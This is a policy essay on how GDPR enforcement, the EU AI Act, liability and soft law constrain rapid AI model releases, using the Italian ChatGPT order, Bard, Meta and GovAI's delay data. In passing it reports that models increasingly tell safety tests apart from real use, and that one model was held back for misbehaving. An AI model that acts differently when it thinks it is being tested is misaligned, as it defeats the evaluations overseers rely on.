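# How Slow Governance Institutions Such as Regulation and Liability Constrain Fast AI Release Cycles

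## Release cycles measured in weeks and rules made over years

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new artificial intelligence (AI) models every few weeks or months. The institutions that might constrain them commonly take years to act: legislatures to write statutes, standards bodies to agree on technical specifications, and courts to decide who pays for harm. Lawyers and economists studied the same mismatch earlier with nanotechnology, drones and the internet, and many concluded that slow institutions fail to constrain fast-changing technology. But a rule that took five years to write can still determine, on the day it applies, whether a model reaches users in a given country and in what form. How often that happens to AI developers depends on the particular rules and releases.

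A release makes a model available outside the company that built it. General availability means any customer can use the model, while a staged release starts with selected users. A frontier model is among the most capable in existence when it comes out.

### The two speeds

The pace is easiest to see at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because the company keeps a dated log of what it offers to software developers. In OpenAI's *Changelog* the GPT-5.6 family appears on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol a week after that. The spring dates below, and the November one, come from endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a table that volunteers maintain. Counting only OpenAI's leading model each time:

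| Model | Released in 2026 | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 |

The average gap is 64 days, or about nine weeks. Some models were also released in stages, which a single date doesn't show. OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026), 13 days before it announced general availability in *GPT‑5.6* (2026). GPT-6 Astra went to organisations first and to ChatGPT subscribers afterwards, according to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT-6 Astra* (2026). A rule that affected only who got a model first could leave the recorded release date unchanged.

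Version numbers are a marketing choice, so it helps to compare models by performance and price. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, with each model at its highest reasoning setting. The cheaper of the two November models, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched the score of September's GPT-6 Astra at $1.01 per task against $6.24. The price of that level of performance had fallen by more than four-fifths in 75 days. Over the same weeks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed GPT-6 Astra on the firm's index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it on some coding tests. A developer that releases nothing for a quarter can expect to fall behind, so even a short legal delay can matter to it.

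Developers also retire models quickly. According to endoflife.date, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and plans to shut it down 16 months later, on 11 December 2026. GPT-5.3 Chat lasted from 3 March to 10 August 2026.

An EU law usually takes one to two years from proposal to adoption if the institutions agree early, and longer if it is contested. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. Its duties began to apply in stages after that. At OpenAI's 2026 pace, about eighteen leading models would come out in those 40 months.

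Technical standards take roughly as long. The International Organization for Standardization says its standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication, and some standards take twice that. The IEEE, an engineers' association, authorised work on the Wi-Fi standard 802.11n in September 2003 and approved the result in September 2009. By 2007 manufacturers were selling certified equipment built to a draft, so the market had settled on much of the standard before the committee finished.

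A civil case that reaches trial in a US federal court typically takes around three years, and appeals add to that. The usual example in technology policy is the antitrust case against Microsoft, which the US Department of Justice filed in May 1998 and settled in November 2001. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, argued on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018) that the market had made the case moot, since Firefox and Chrome came to rival Microsoft's browser without government help. But an appeals court threw out the order to break up Microsoft in June 2001, before Firefox 1.0 appeared in 2004 and Chrome in 2008. Both browsers grew while the settlement's restrictions on Microsoft were in force, which lasted until 2011. Whether the restrictions helped them is open to argument. The case shows how long a lawsuit can take, but it is weak evidence that the lawsuit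 was pointless.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The gap between the two speeds is called the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, wrote in 2011 of "successive waves of technical change" reaching societies faster than regulators could respond. Marchant's 2021 essay for the Carnegie Council, *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, defines the problem as a technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. In the essay's example, nanotechnology, some participants in discussions Marchant attended around 2006 insisted that only binding law could govern the field, but fifteen years later the United States still had no law specific to it.

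Thierer blamed government as well as fast technology. He argued that government slows down with age because each new layer of rules makes the existing ones harder to change, and that the public takes up new products so quickly that officials can no longer take them away. The argument about adoption has grown stronger since. Tekla Emborg noted in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. Technology also overtook the AI Act while lawmakers were still drafting it. The Commission's 2021 text covered systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, so in late 2023 negotiators were still arguing about how to fit in the models behind ChatGPT.

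The British scholar David Collingridge described a deeper difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change it cheaply but does not yet know which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He cited an early twentieth-century Royal Commission on the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the car's most serious problem. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and decisions that are easy to reverse, because he thought better forecasting would not solve the problem.

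A similar dilemma now shapes official thinking about AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities rise quickly while evidence about risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting may leave society exposed. The report also says that safety tests before release have become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. This keeps regulators longer in Collingridge's early phase, when they know little about a technology's effects.

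The late phase looks different for AI than it did for cars. Individual models are easy to change, and OpenAI replaces its own every few months, withdrawing the old ones with some notice. But the ways people and businesses use these models become hard to undo. A rule about how a developer tests or documents its next model is therefore not too late just because this year's models are already out, but a rule meant to stop hundreds of millions of people from relying on chatbots probably would be.

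### Slow layers that set limits

A second tradition treats differences in speed as normal, and even useful. In *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999), Stewart Brand divides civilisation into six layers, which are, from fastest to slowest, fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. The fast layers try things out and absorb shocks, while the slow ones keep what has worked and limit the fast ones. In his view, governance should move more slowly than commerce, and forcing one layer to move at another's speed causes trouble.

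The economist Oliver Williamson gave the idea a more exact form in a 2000 article in the *Journal of Economic Literature*. It has four levels, each with a typical time for change:

- customs, norms and religion, which change over 100 to 1,000 years
- the formal rules of the game, such as constitutions, property law, courts and bureaucracies, over 10 to 100 years
- governance in a narrow sense, meaning the contracts and organisations through which people do business, over 1 to 10 years
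- prices, quantities and employment, which adjust continuously

Each level in Williamson's framework constrains the one below it. Feedback also runs upward, though he mostly set it aside. A model launch belongs at the bottom, alongside prices. The developer's contracts with its cloud suppliers and business customers sit one level up, and copyright, data protection and product liability law sit above those. These laws set in advance what any company may do with personal data or what it owes to someone its product injures, so they apply to GPT-6.2 without having to react to it. On Williamson's timescale, a statute made in three or four years is quick.

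Writing a rule takes years, but applying an existing one may take days, particularly where an official can act without new legislation. This answers part of the pacing problem, because the gap opens mainly where a new technology raises a question that existing rules don't cover. Still, Brand's and Williamson's schemes are classifications. Both writers assumed that slow layers constrain fast ones, and neither offered a way to tell whether a particular law changed a particular product.

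### Faster law, voluntary codes or old law

Writers who accept that law lags technology disagree about what to do. Emborg wanted the EU to make rules faster. One tool for this is the delegated act, which lets the Commission amend non-essential parts of a law without repeating the full legislative procedure. In 2023 the debate was over how far such acts could change the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Under its own draft, the Commission could change only particular uses within fixed areas such as law enforcement, while the Parliament's version would have let the Commission add or remove whole areas. Emborg also backed a central AI Office in constant contact with developers, with power to issue binding decisions and urgent interim orders. Officials who can update a rule in months may be able to regulate a model while people are still using it.

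Delegated acts weaken democratic control because they need no active vote from the Parliament or the member states' governments, although either can block them. Emborg concedes this in a Verfassungsblog piece, but deals less well with the worry that shifting rules discourage investment. Emborg answers it by listing the EU's own spending on AI, which doesn't reduce companies' uncertainty about the duties they will face next year.

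Marchant preferred soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court enforces directly. Soft law is available now, crosses borders, and is easy to drop when it fails. However, Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised. The better ones were enforced indirectly. Leading journals, for instance, publish stem cell research only from scientists who follow the field's agreed standards. Companies developing self-driving cars have a reason to follow private standards because they want to avoid formal regulation, and courts and insurers can later treat a well-established code as the measure of reasonable care.

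Those last pressures all depend on binding law in the background. Soft law seems to work best when companies expect it to become binding, and Marchant admits in his Carnegie Council essay that it works worst where following it would cut profits. That is the case with many AI risks. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law.

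The third position is that law should stay slow and general. In *Law Proofing the Future* (January 2026), Dickinson argues that societies greet each new technology with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the legislation usually ages badly. Large firms are better placed than small ones to shape it. Lawmakers can't gather the scattered knowledge they would need to get the details right. American agencies must follow procedures so burdensome that they avoid updating their rules, a condition scholars call ossification. On this view, existing law on fraud, contract and injury already covers most of what AI will do.

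Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, make the most direct case for courts. Liability for defamation has never depended on whether a person composed the false words, so courts can extend it to a chatbot's output without a new statute. Lawsuits also bring out facts about real failures that nobody could have listed beforehand. Dickinson and Frazier admit that courts are slow but reply that "slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is locking in mistakes." If legislatures insist on acting, they want statutes that expire unless renewed, take effect only once an agency can enforce them, and require a later review of results. Expiry dates apply something close to Collingridge's remedy to the law itself, by keeping it reversible.

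Liability is weak where no victim can yet prove an injury, because a court has to wait for one who can. That works for a crashed car or a ruined reputation, but much less well for harm spread thinly over millions of people, and hardly at all for a catastrophe. Dickinson and Frazier would fill such gaps with narrow, temporary statutes, but they doubt that politicians will write them.

This camp warns that statutes are hard to undo and that one large market's rule ends up governing everyone. A Californian flammability rule for furniture, for example, became in effect a national standard and spread flame-retardant chemicals across the country. Ironically, the warning only makes sense if slow law does constrain fast industries, since there would be little to warn against if they simply outran it.

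### How to tell whether a rule binds

A rule binds a developer when it changes what the developer does. Showing this requires knowing what the developer did, estimating what it would probably have done without the rule, and having evidence that the two differ. The estimate is the hardest of these because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule.

The timing of a legal constraint also matters. Approval before release requires a developer to satisfy a rule before a model goes to users. Liability after harm requires a developer to pay once harm has occurred and someone has proved it or reached a settlement, so it affects a release only through the prospect of paying. In anticipatory compliance, a developer changes its conduct before a rule applies or is enforced because it expects the rule to come. Approval tends to leave a visible trace, such as a delayed release date, while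 the effects of liability and anticipation can look like ordinary product decisions.

OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026 show how easy it is to overstate the law's effect. The company said that GPT-6 Astra took extra time because it had to meet OpenAI's own safety and alignment standards, NDTV Profit reported. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (Schenck, 2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra later that month for misbehaving, while the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol went out on 29 September. Neither account mentions a legal requirement, and the simplest reading is that no rule caused either delay. The law may still have had an indirect effect, because a company may keep strict internal standards partly in expectation of regulation, and some US states now hold developers to the safety rules they publish.

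Company statements can overstate or understate the effect of regulation. A firm lobbying against a law has reason to blame it for a delay, while a firm that wants a regulator's goodwill has reason to present a forced change as voluntary. Statements that go against the speaker's interests, such as an admission in a court filing or a warning to investors, deserve more weight.

Comparison between places is usually better evidence. Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in that state while continuing elsewhere, and it is hard to think of another explanation. The causes of regional gaps in AI products are often less clear. On 29 September OpenAI added a faster mode for GPT-6 Astra that customers could run with processing kept inside the United States but not inside the EU. Nine days later it offered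 the same mode for GPT-6.1 Sol with both options. European law had not changed in those nine days, so a shortage of suitable computers in Europe is at least as likely a reason for the earlier gap as regulation. The evidence is stronger when a product is missing only where a rule applies, the regulator has put its objection on record, and the product appears once the developer has addressed that objection.

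## European data protection law and the models that reached Europe late

The best evidence of that kind concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The EU adopted it in April 2016, years before anyone sold a chatbot built on a language model, and it has applied since May 2018. It regulates what organisations do with personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, rather than software releases. Language models come under it because developers train them on text copied from the web, which includes information about named people, and then collect more personal data from users' conversations.

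### How the GDPR applies to a language model

Under European data protection law, an organisation needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. Three are relevant to chatbots: the person's consent, a contract with that person, and the organisation's "legitimate interests". A developer that copies billions of web pages has no contract with the people mentioned on them and can't realistically ask them all for consent, which leaves legitimate interests. To use this basis, the developer must name a specific interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against the rights of the people concerned, who may then object. Sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or politics, needs a further justification, and a scraped dataset will contain plenty of it.

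The developer must also tell people what it does with their data, including people who have never used its product, and the data must be accurate. The accuracy duty suits a customer database, where a clerk can correct a wrong address, but a language model composes its answers from statistical patterns, so it may state something false about a real person when there is no single record to correct.

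If processing is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must first write a data protection impact assessment setting out the risks and planned safeguards. Otherwise, a developer can usually launch without asking anyone for permission.

National data protection authorities enforce all this. They can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover and order it to limit or stop its processing. Officials can use this standing power to stop processing at once, without new legislation, and it covers foreign companies that serve people in Europe. Such an order formally applies to data, not the model, but a chatbot can't answer without processing what the user types, so in practice the company has to switch the service off.

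Which authority acts depends on where the company has its European base. Google, Meta and X have theirs in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) takes the lead on their cross-border cases. A company with no European base can face action from every national authority at once.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

OpenAI was in that exposed position when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy while it investigated. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, listed the Garante's four objections. OpenAI had given people no privacy notice, it had no proper legal basis for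 training on their data, ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong answers about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages even though its terms set a minimum of 13. In response, OpenAI blocked users in Italy.

The two sides then moved fast. They met by video on 5 April, OpenAI wrote on the following two days offering to cooperate and asking for the order to end, and on 11 April the Garante set its terms. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) contains nine measures. OpenAI had to complete seven of them by 30 April to get the order suspended:

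- publish a notice, addressed to non-users as well as users, explaining how it trains on personal data
- show that notice to people before they register
- let people object to training on data about them that came from third parties
- let users object to training on their own conversations, if OpenAI relied on legitimate interests
- let people correct false output about themselves, or have their data erased where correction was technically impossible
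- stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interests
- ask everyone connecting from Italy for their age, and turn away those who gave one under 18

These requirements did not force OpenAI to retrain or withdraw its model. Accuracy is the hardest duty for a language model to meet, and there the Garante settled for a measure that OpenAI could carry out.

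ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI applied its changes, including a form for opting out of training, across Europe. The Garante said in a statement, reported in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), that OpenAI had also made some of the new information available to people outside Europe.

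The penalty took far longer. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, and PPC Land (2026) reported its reasoning when the text came out in May. The court held that the case should have moved to Dublin, as other countries' cases against OpenAI had, because the DPC had recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its European base in February 2024. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Italian case produced the only final GDPR decision anywhere in Europe about the period of ChatGPT's launch.

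The Garante's emergency order changed the product within a month, while three years of formal proceedings added nothing enforceable. OpenAI met the conditions for restoring service in Italy, but the Garante later concluded that it had never carried out the ninth measure, a public information campaign in the Italian media, which was due on 15 May, after the service was back.

### Bard: a pause without an order

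In May 2023 Google announced a "worldwide" launch of Bard, the chatbot now called Gemini, that left out the EU, Neowin reported. That month it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned an EU launch in June. In mid-June the DPC's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said the regulator had not received a detailed briefing or seen an impact assessment, according to Silicon Republic. The DPC sent Google a detailed set of questions, and Google paused the launch, though no authority ever issued an order about Bard.

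Bard opened across Europe on 13 July. By then Google had added clearer notices about how it used and stored data, and a setting that let users refuse to have their conversations reviewed. It also promised the DPC a report after three months of operation, Doyle told The Irish Times (2023).

Bard is close to ideal evidence, but Google may have needed part of the delay for translation anyway. *Bard's latest update* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023) announced the July expansion, which also brought Bard to Brazil for the first time and extended it to more than 40 languages. It is therefore safer to count the delay from the planned June launch (about four weeks) than from the May announcement (about nine).

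The DPC was also slow to begin formal proceedings. In September 2024, it opened an inquiry into whether Google had met any duty it had to assess the risks before developing PaLM 2, the model behind Bard in 2023 (Data Protection Commission, 2024). Google had by then replaced PaLM 2 with its Gemini models.

### Meta's year without European posts

Meta's dispute with the DPC was about training. In 2024 Meta planned to train its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram, and gave Europeans until 26 June to opt out, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*. On 14 June the DPC announced that Meta had paused the plan across Europe. Meta then said it could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe either because the assistant would be second-rate without European data.

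Regulators had not settled what the law required, so the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities agree common positions. The board adopted an opinion on 17 December 2024. According to King & Spalding's *EU & UK AI Roundup* (2025), the opinion covers when a model counts as anonymous, how a developer can justify relying on legitimate interests, and whether unlawful training makes later use of the model unlawful. The board accepted that developers could rely on legitimate interests, assessed case by case, so Meta could plan on that basis.

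Meta began training on 27 May 2025, the date RTÉ reported, 347 days after the pause. By then it had rewritten its notices, simplified the objection forms, given people longer to respond and added technical safeguards, such as removing identifying details from the data and filtering the model's output. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, the result "bore little resemblance to its original proposal". That seems overstated, because Meta still used adults' public posts by default and left it to each user to object.

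Meta released a text-only version of the assistant in the EU in March 2025, two months before it trained on any of those posts, so it could launch without that data. Meta may still have thought the legal risk too high until the board had given its opinion. It may also have kept the assistant back partly to put pressure on regulators. The public record is consistent with either explanation.

X, Elon Musk's social network, did not pause, and in August 2024 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop it from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts. No lead authority had used those powers over AI before. X agreed to stop, and the case ended in September. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records a new inquiry into X's training, opened in spring 2025.

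### Voice, pictures and video

Features that handle sound and images seem to have met more obstacles in Europe than text features. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 everywhere except the EU, the UK and a few neighbouring countries, which got it at the end of February 2025. A more natural voice mode for ChatGPT reached paying users in the EU in October 2024, about a month after Americans had it. Meta licensed the text models in its Llama 3.2 family to Europeans that autumn but withheld those that could interpret images. A plausible reason is that a recorded voice or face identifies a person directly, and the GDPR has stricter rules for data used to recognise people that way than for ordinary text.

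The evidence is weaker than for Bard because no regulator put a comparable objection to these launches on record. Commentators also tend to lump different laws together. Fortune (2025) blamed Europe's "stringent legal landscape" for delays to products including Sora, Meta's assistant and Apple's AI features. But Apple had blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that obliges large platforms to open their systems to rivals, so changing the GDPR would not have helped Apple.

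### How often it happened

The fullest count comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It lists 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares when, and whether, each one reached the US, the EU and the UK. Where a model came late or never, GovAI judged the most likely reason from public sources.

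| Compared with the US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days (Claude 3 Opus, web app only) | none |

The overall percentages correspond to roughly 41 releases for the EU and 26 for the UK. These add up to nearly the study's total of 68 delays and non-releases, so the researchers appear to have counted a model twice if it was late in both places. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68, or 82%, mainly to regulation. Data protection was the main regulatory barrier, particularly the rules on training with personal data. Another nine delays or non-releases were mainly caused by too little computing power, missing language support, or a product that wasn't ready.

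The bottom row of the table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one ranking. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus led the index in spring 2024, when Europeans had to wait 71 days to use it in Anthropic's web app. European software developers could use the same model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day. This suggests that the delay came from duties attached to the app, because a GDPR problem with the data inside the model would have affected both routes. A consumer app makes Anthropic directly responsible for what millions of people type into it, whereas a business that builds on the interface takes on much of that responsibility itself.

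GovAI's researchers had to infer motives from public sources, so some of the attributions behind the 82% figure may be wrong. But even if a third of the 56 attributions to regulation were wrong, regulation would still account for more than half of the total. The percentages are harder to interpret because they give a minor model the same weight as a leading one and cover four American companies, leaving out X, Apple, Microsoft and every Chinese developer. They also exclude anything a company changed in order to launch on time.

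In *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, Figueiredo (2026) highlighted that GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any model. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the dataset, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

### Why the delays became rarer

Delays and non-releases generally fell over the eight years, and GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. The companies had restricted a few specialised models to selected users. By then, US limits on foreign access seemed to GovAI to be the bigger obstacle for Europeans.

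GovAI offers two explanations. The first is that the companies grew from research groups into businesses, with compliance staff and a commercial reason to sell everywhere. The second is that regulators clarified how the law applied to language models, above all through the December 2024 opinion. Both happened over the same years, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

A change of regulator probably helped as well. Once OpenAI had a recognised base in Dublin, it no longer had to satisfy authorities in thirty countries one by one (the GDPR also covers Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). This is more convenient for companies, but it concentrates the work in Ireland's DPC. The DPC ended 2025 with 295 staff, and its new cases had risen by 45% in a year to 16,160. Many complainants were using AI to write their submissions, which made them longer and more complicated.

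The GDPR may still bind developers even though delays have become less common. If a company writes its impact assessment and builds its objection form before launch, GovAI's dataset will show only an on-time release.

### Why the UK waited less

The UK kept the GDPR almost word for word when it left the EU, so the text of the law does not explain most of the difference between 11% and 7%. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU enforcing the rules more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how they applied.

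Bard again gives the clearest comparison. On 15 June 2023, two days after news broke that the DPC had held up Google's launch, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office asked Google for its impact assessments on Bard and PaLM 2, much the same documents the DPC wanted (ICO, 2023). But British users had been able to use Bard since March, and they kept using it while Google replied. Google had launched Bard in the UK but not the EU nine days before Italy's order against ChatGPT, so fear of a similar order can't have been the original reason for leaving out the EU. Part of the reason may be that Bard worked only in English at first.

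Meta's training followed a similar pattern. Meta paused in both the UK and the EU in June 2024. By September it had announced that it would restart in the UK, eight months before it restarted in the EU. The ICO had let the plan go ahead under its supervision, while the DPC waited for the European Data Protection Board.

The ICO has since shown that supervision can bring improvements without delays. On 8 October 2026, after a two-year programme, it reported that ten developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, had made or promised improvements. Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026) notes that an eleventh, xAI, is under formal investigation over Grok. According to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), the ICO found that some developers had not shown that they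 needed the personal data they used, or had told people only that training data "may incidentally include personal data". The National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* adds that many did not know well enough whether their datasets contained personal data.

### What users gained and what it cost them

European regulators can point to real changes. Because of the Italian order, people who had never used ChatGPT could object to OpenAI training on information about them. Before Europeans started using Bard, Google explained more clearly how it handled conversations. Meta gave users longer notice and a form that was easier to use, and X stopped using European posts. The DPC wrote in its annual report that innovation and regulation "can and must co-exist".

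The value of these gains is harder to judge. The regulators' accounts don't include how many people used the objection forms, so it is unclear how many people the forms protected. The ICO's findings also suggest that pressure over one product did not bring general compliance, since companies that had already changed their European services were still falling short of very similar British rules in 2026. Regulators seem to have the most leverage just before a release. The DPC got its changes to Bard in about four weeks because Google wanted to launch, whereas the ICO needed two years to get its commitments, some of which companies have yet to fulfil.

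The delays mostly lasted weeks, and they affected some of the best products available. Europeans waited 71 days for Claude 3 Opus, longer than the average gap between OpenAI's leading models in 2026. At today's pace, a delay that long could make Europeans miss most of a model's time as one of the leading models. John Lidiard, a GovAI author, asks policymakers to count delayed access as one factor when they design and apply rules on AI (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). He does not argue that the delays are a reason to scrap the GDPR.

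In November 2025 the European Commission moved some way towards the critics' position by proposing to amend the GDPR to make clear that developers can rely on legitimate interests when they train AI. The European Parliament was still considering the change in mid-2026. GovAI had found no delayed public releases in the preceding five months.

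## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The GDPR covers chatbots only incidentally, because they use personal data, but the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates the models themselves. One chapter places duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. GovAI found no strong evidence that these duties had delayed any model's release up to May 2026. The main reason seems to be that developers have a good deal to do before release but don't have to wait for official approval. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026, and its first serious case raises the question of whether the Act applies to a model that a developer is still testing.

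### From proposal to enforcement

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no clear place for general-purpose models, because its requirements depended on a system's intended use. National governments added such models to their version in late 2022 but left most of the detail for later. The Parliament's version of June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT was released, set specific duties for foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving such models to codes of conduct, partly out of concern for European developers such as Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg.

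In December 2023 negotiators settled on two tiers of rules. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also look for large-scale dangers and reduce them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI among these dangers. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Lawmakers left the practical detail to a code of practice, which independent experts would draft after consulting developers and civil society. France, Germany and Italy had wanted a similar code, but without binding duties behind it.

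| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Code of Practice comes out |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| Late August 2026 | The Commission sends its first formal requests for information |
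| December 2026 or January 2027 | Reported date for formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties begin for models released before August 2025 |

The Code was due by 2 May 2025. It appeared on 10 July, and the Commission's guidelines on who has to comply followed on 18 July, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). Developers therefore had the final Code for 23 days before their duties began, though they had been commenting on drafts since the previous autumn.

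The long grace period for older models probably matters less than its length suggests. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Developers retire models so quickly that few of the older ones are likely to be in wide use by then. An amending law of July 2026, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

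### What a developer must do, and when

Most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models are in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 requires developers of all such models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk. Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, test them adversarially (try to make them misbehave), reduce risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft (Foo, 2025, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, Reuters).

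The Act sets few deadlines for this work. The Code of Practice adds deadlines in its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to systemic-risk models. Companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

The first step for a developer planning a very large training run is to notify the Commission, well before release, that the model will cross the compute threshold. The developer must do so within two weeks of knowing this, which may be before training starts. The developer can continue without waiting for a reply.

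The developer then needs a safety framework that states how much risk it will accept. Under the Code, it must have this in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy. A new entrant that leaves the framework until late could have to delay release by two weeks, but an established developer already has one and only has to keep it up to date.

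The developer then assesses the model's risks by testing it and comparing the results with the limits in its framework. It may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, so this step could stop a launch indefinitely. But the developer both writes the limits and makes the judgement, and the AI Office sees its reasoning at about the time of the public release.

Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process, or unless the developer searched early and found no suitable evaluator. When outside evaluation is required, it can delay a launch while the evaluators get access, run their tests and report back. A developer that releases a model every nine weeks therefore has a reason to argue that each one is similar to the last.

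The results go into a model report, which describes the model, the tests and the reasons for release. The developer must give the AI Office this report by the day of release. The Code allows a developer acting in good faith to send a shorter interim version and follow with the full report up to 15 business days later, so that the paperwork does not delay the release.

After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and gives independent evaluators free access to it. The Code's deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health or property.

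| Step | When | Effect on a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Within two weeks of knowing the model will cross the threshold | None |
| Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | By release | Paperwork |
| Safety framework | At least two weeks before release | Can delay a developer's first such model |
| Risk assessment and decision to proceed | Before release | Can delay or stop a launch |
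| Outside evaluation | Before release, with exceptions | Can delay a launch |
| Model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report is in | Mostly paperwork |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days after learning of the incident | None |

Leading developers say they would take all the steps that can delay a launch even without the Act. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, before negotiators had finished the Act. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was roughly what the Code would have required if the company had judged the risk unacceptable. This overlap makes the Act's effect on release dates very hard to detect, and it is also a reason to expect a small effect for the largest companies.

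### Who signed the Code

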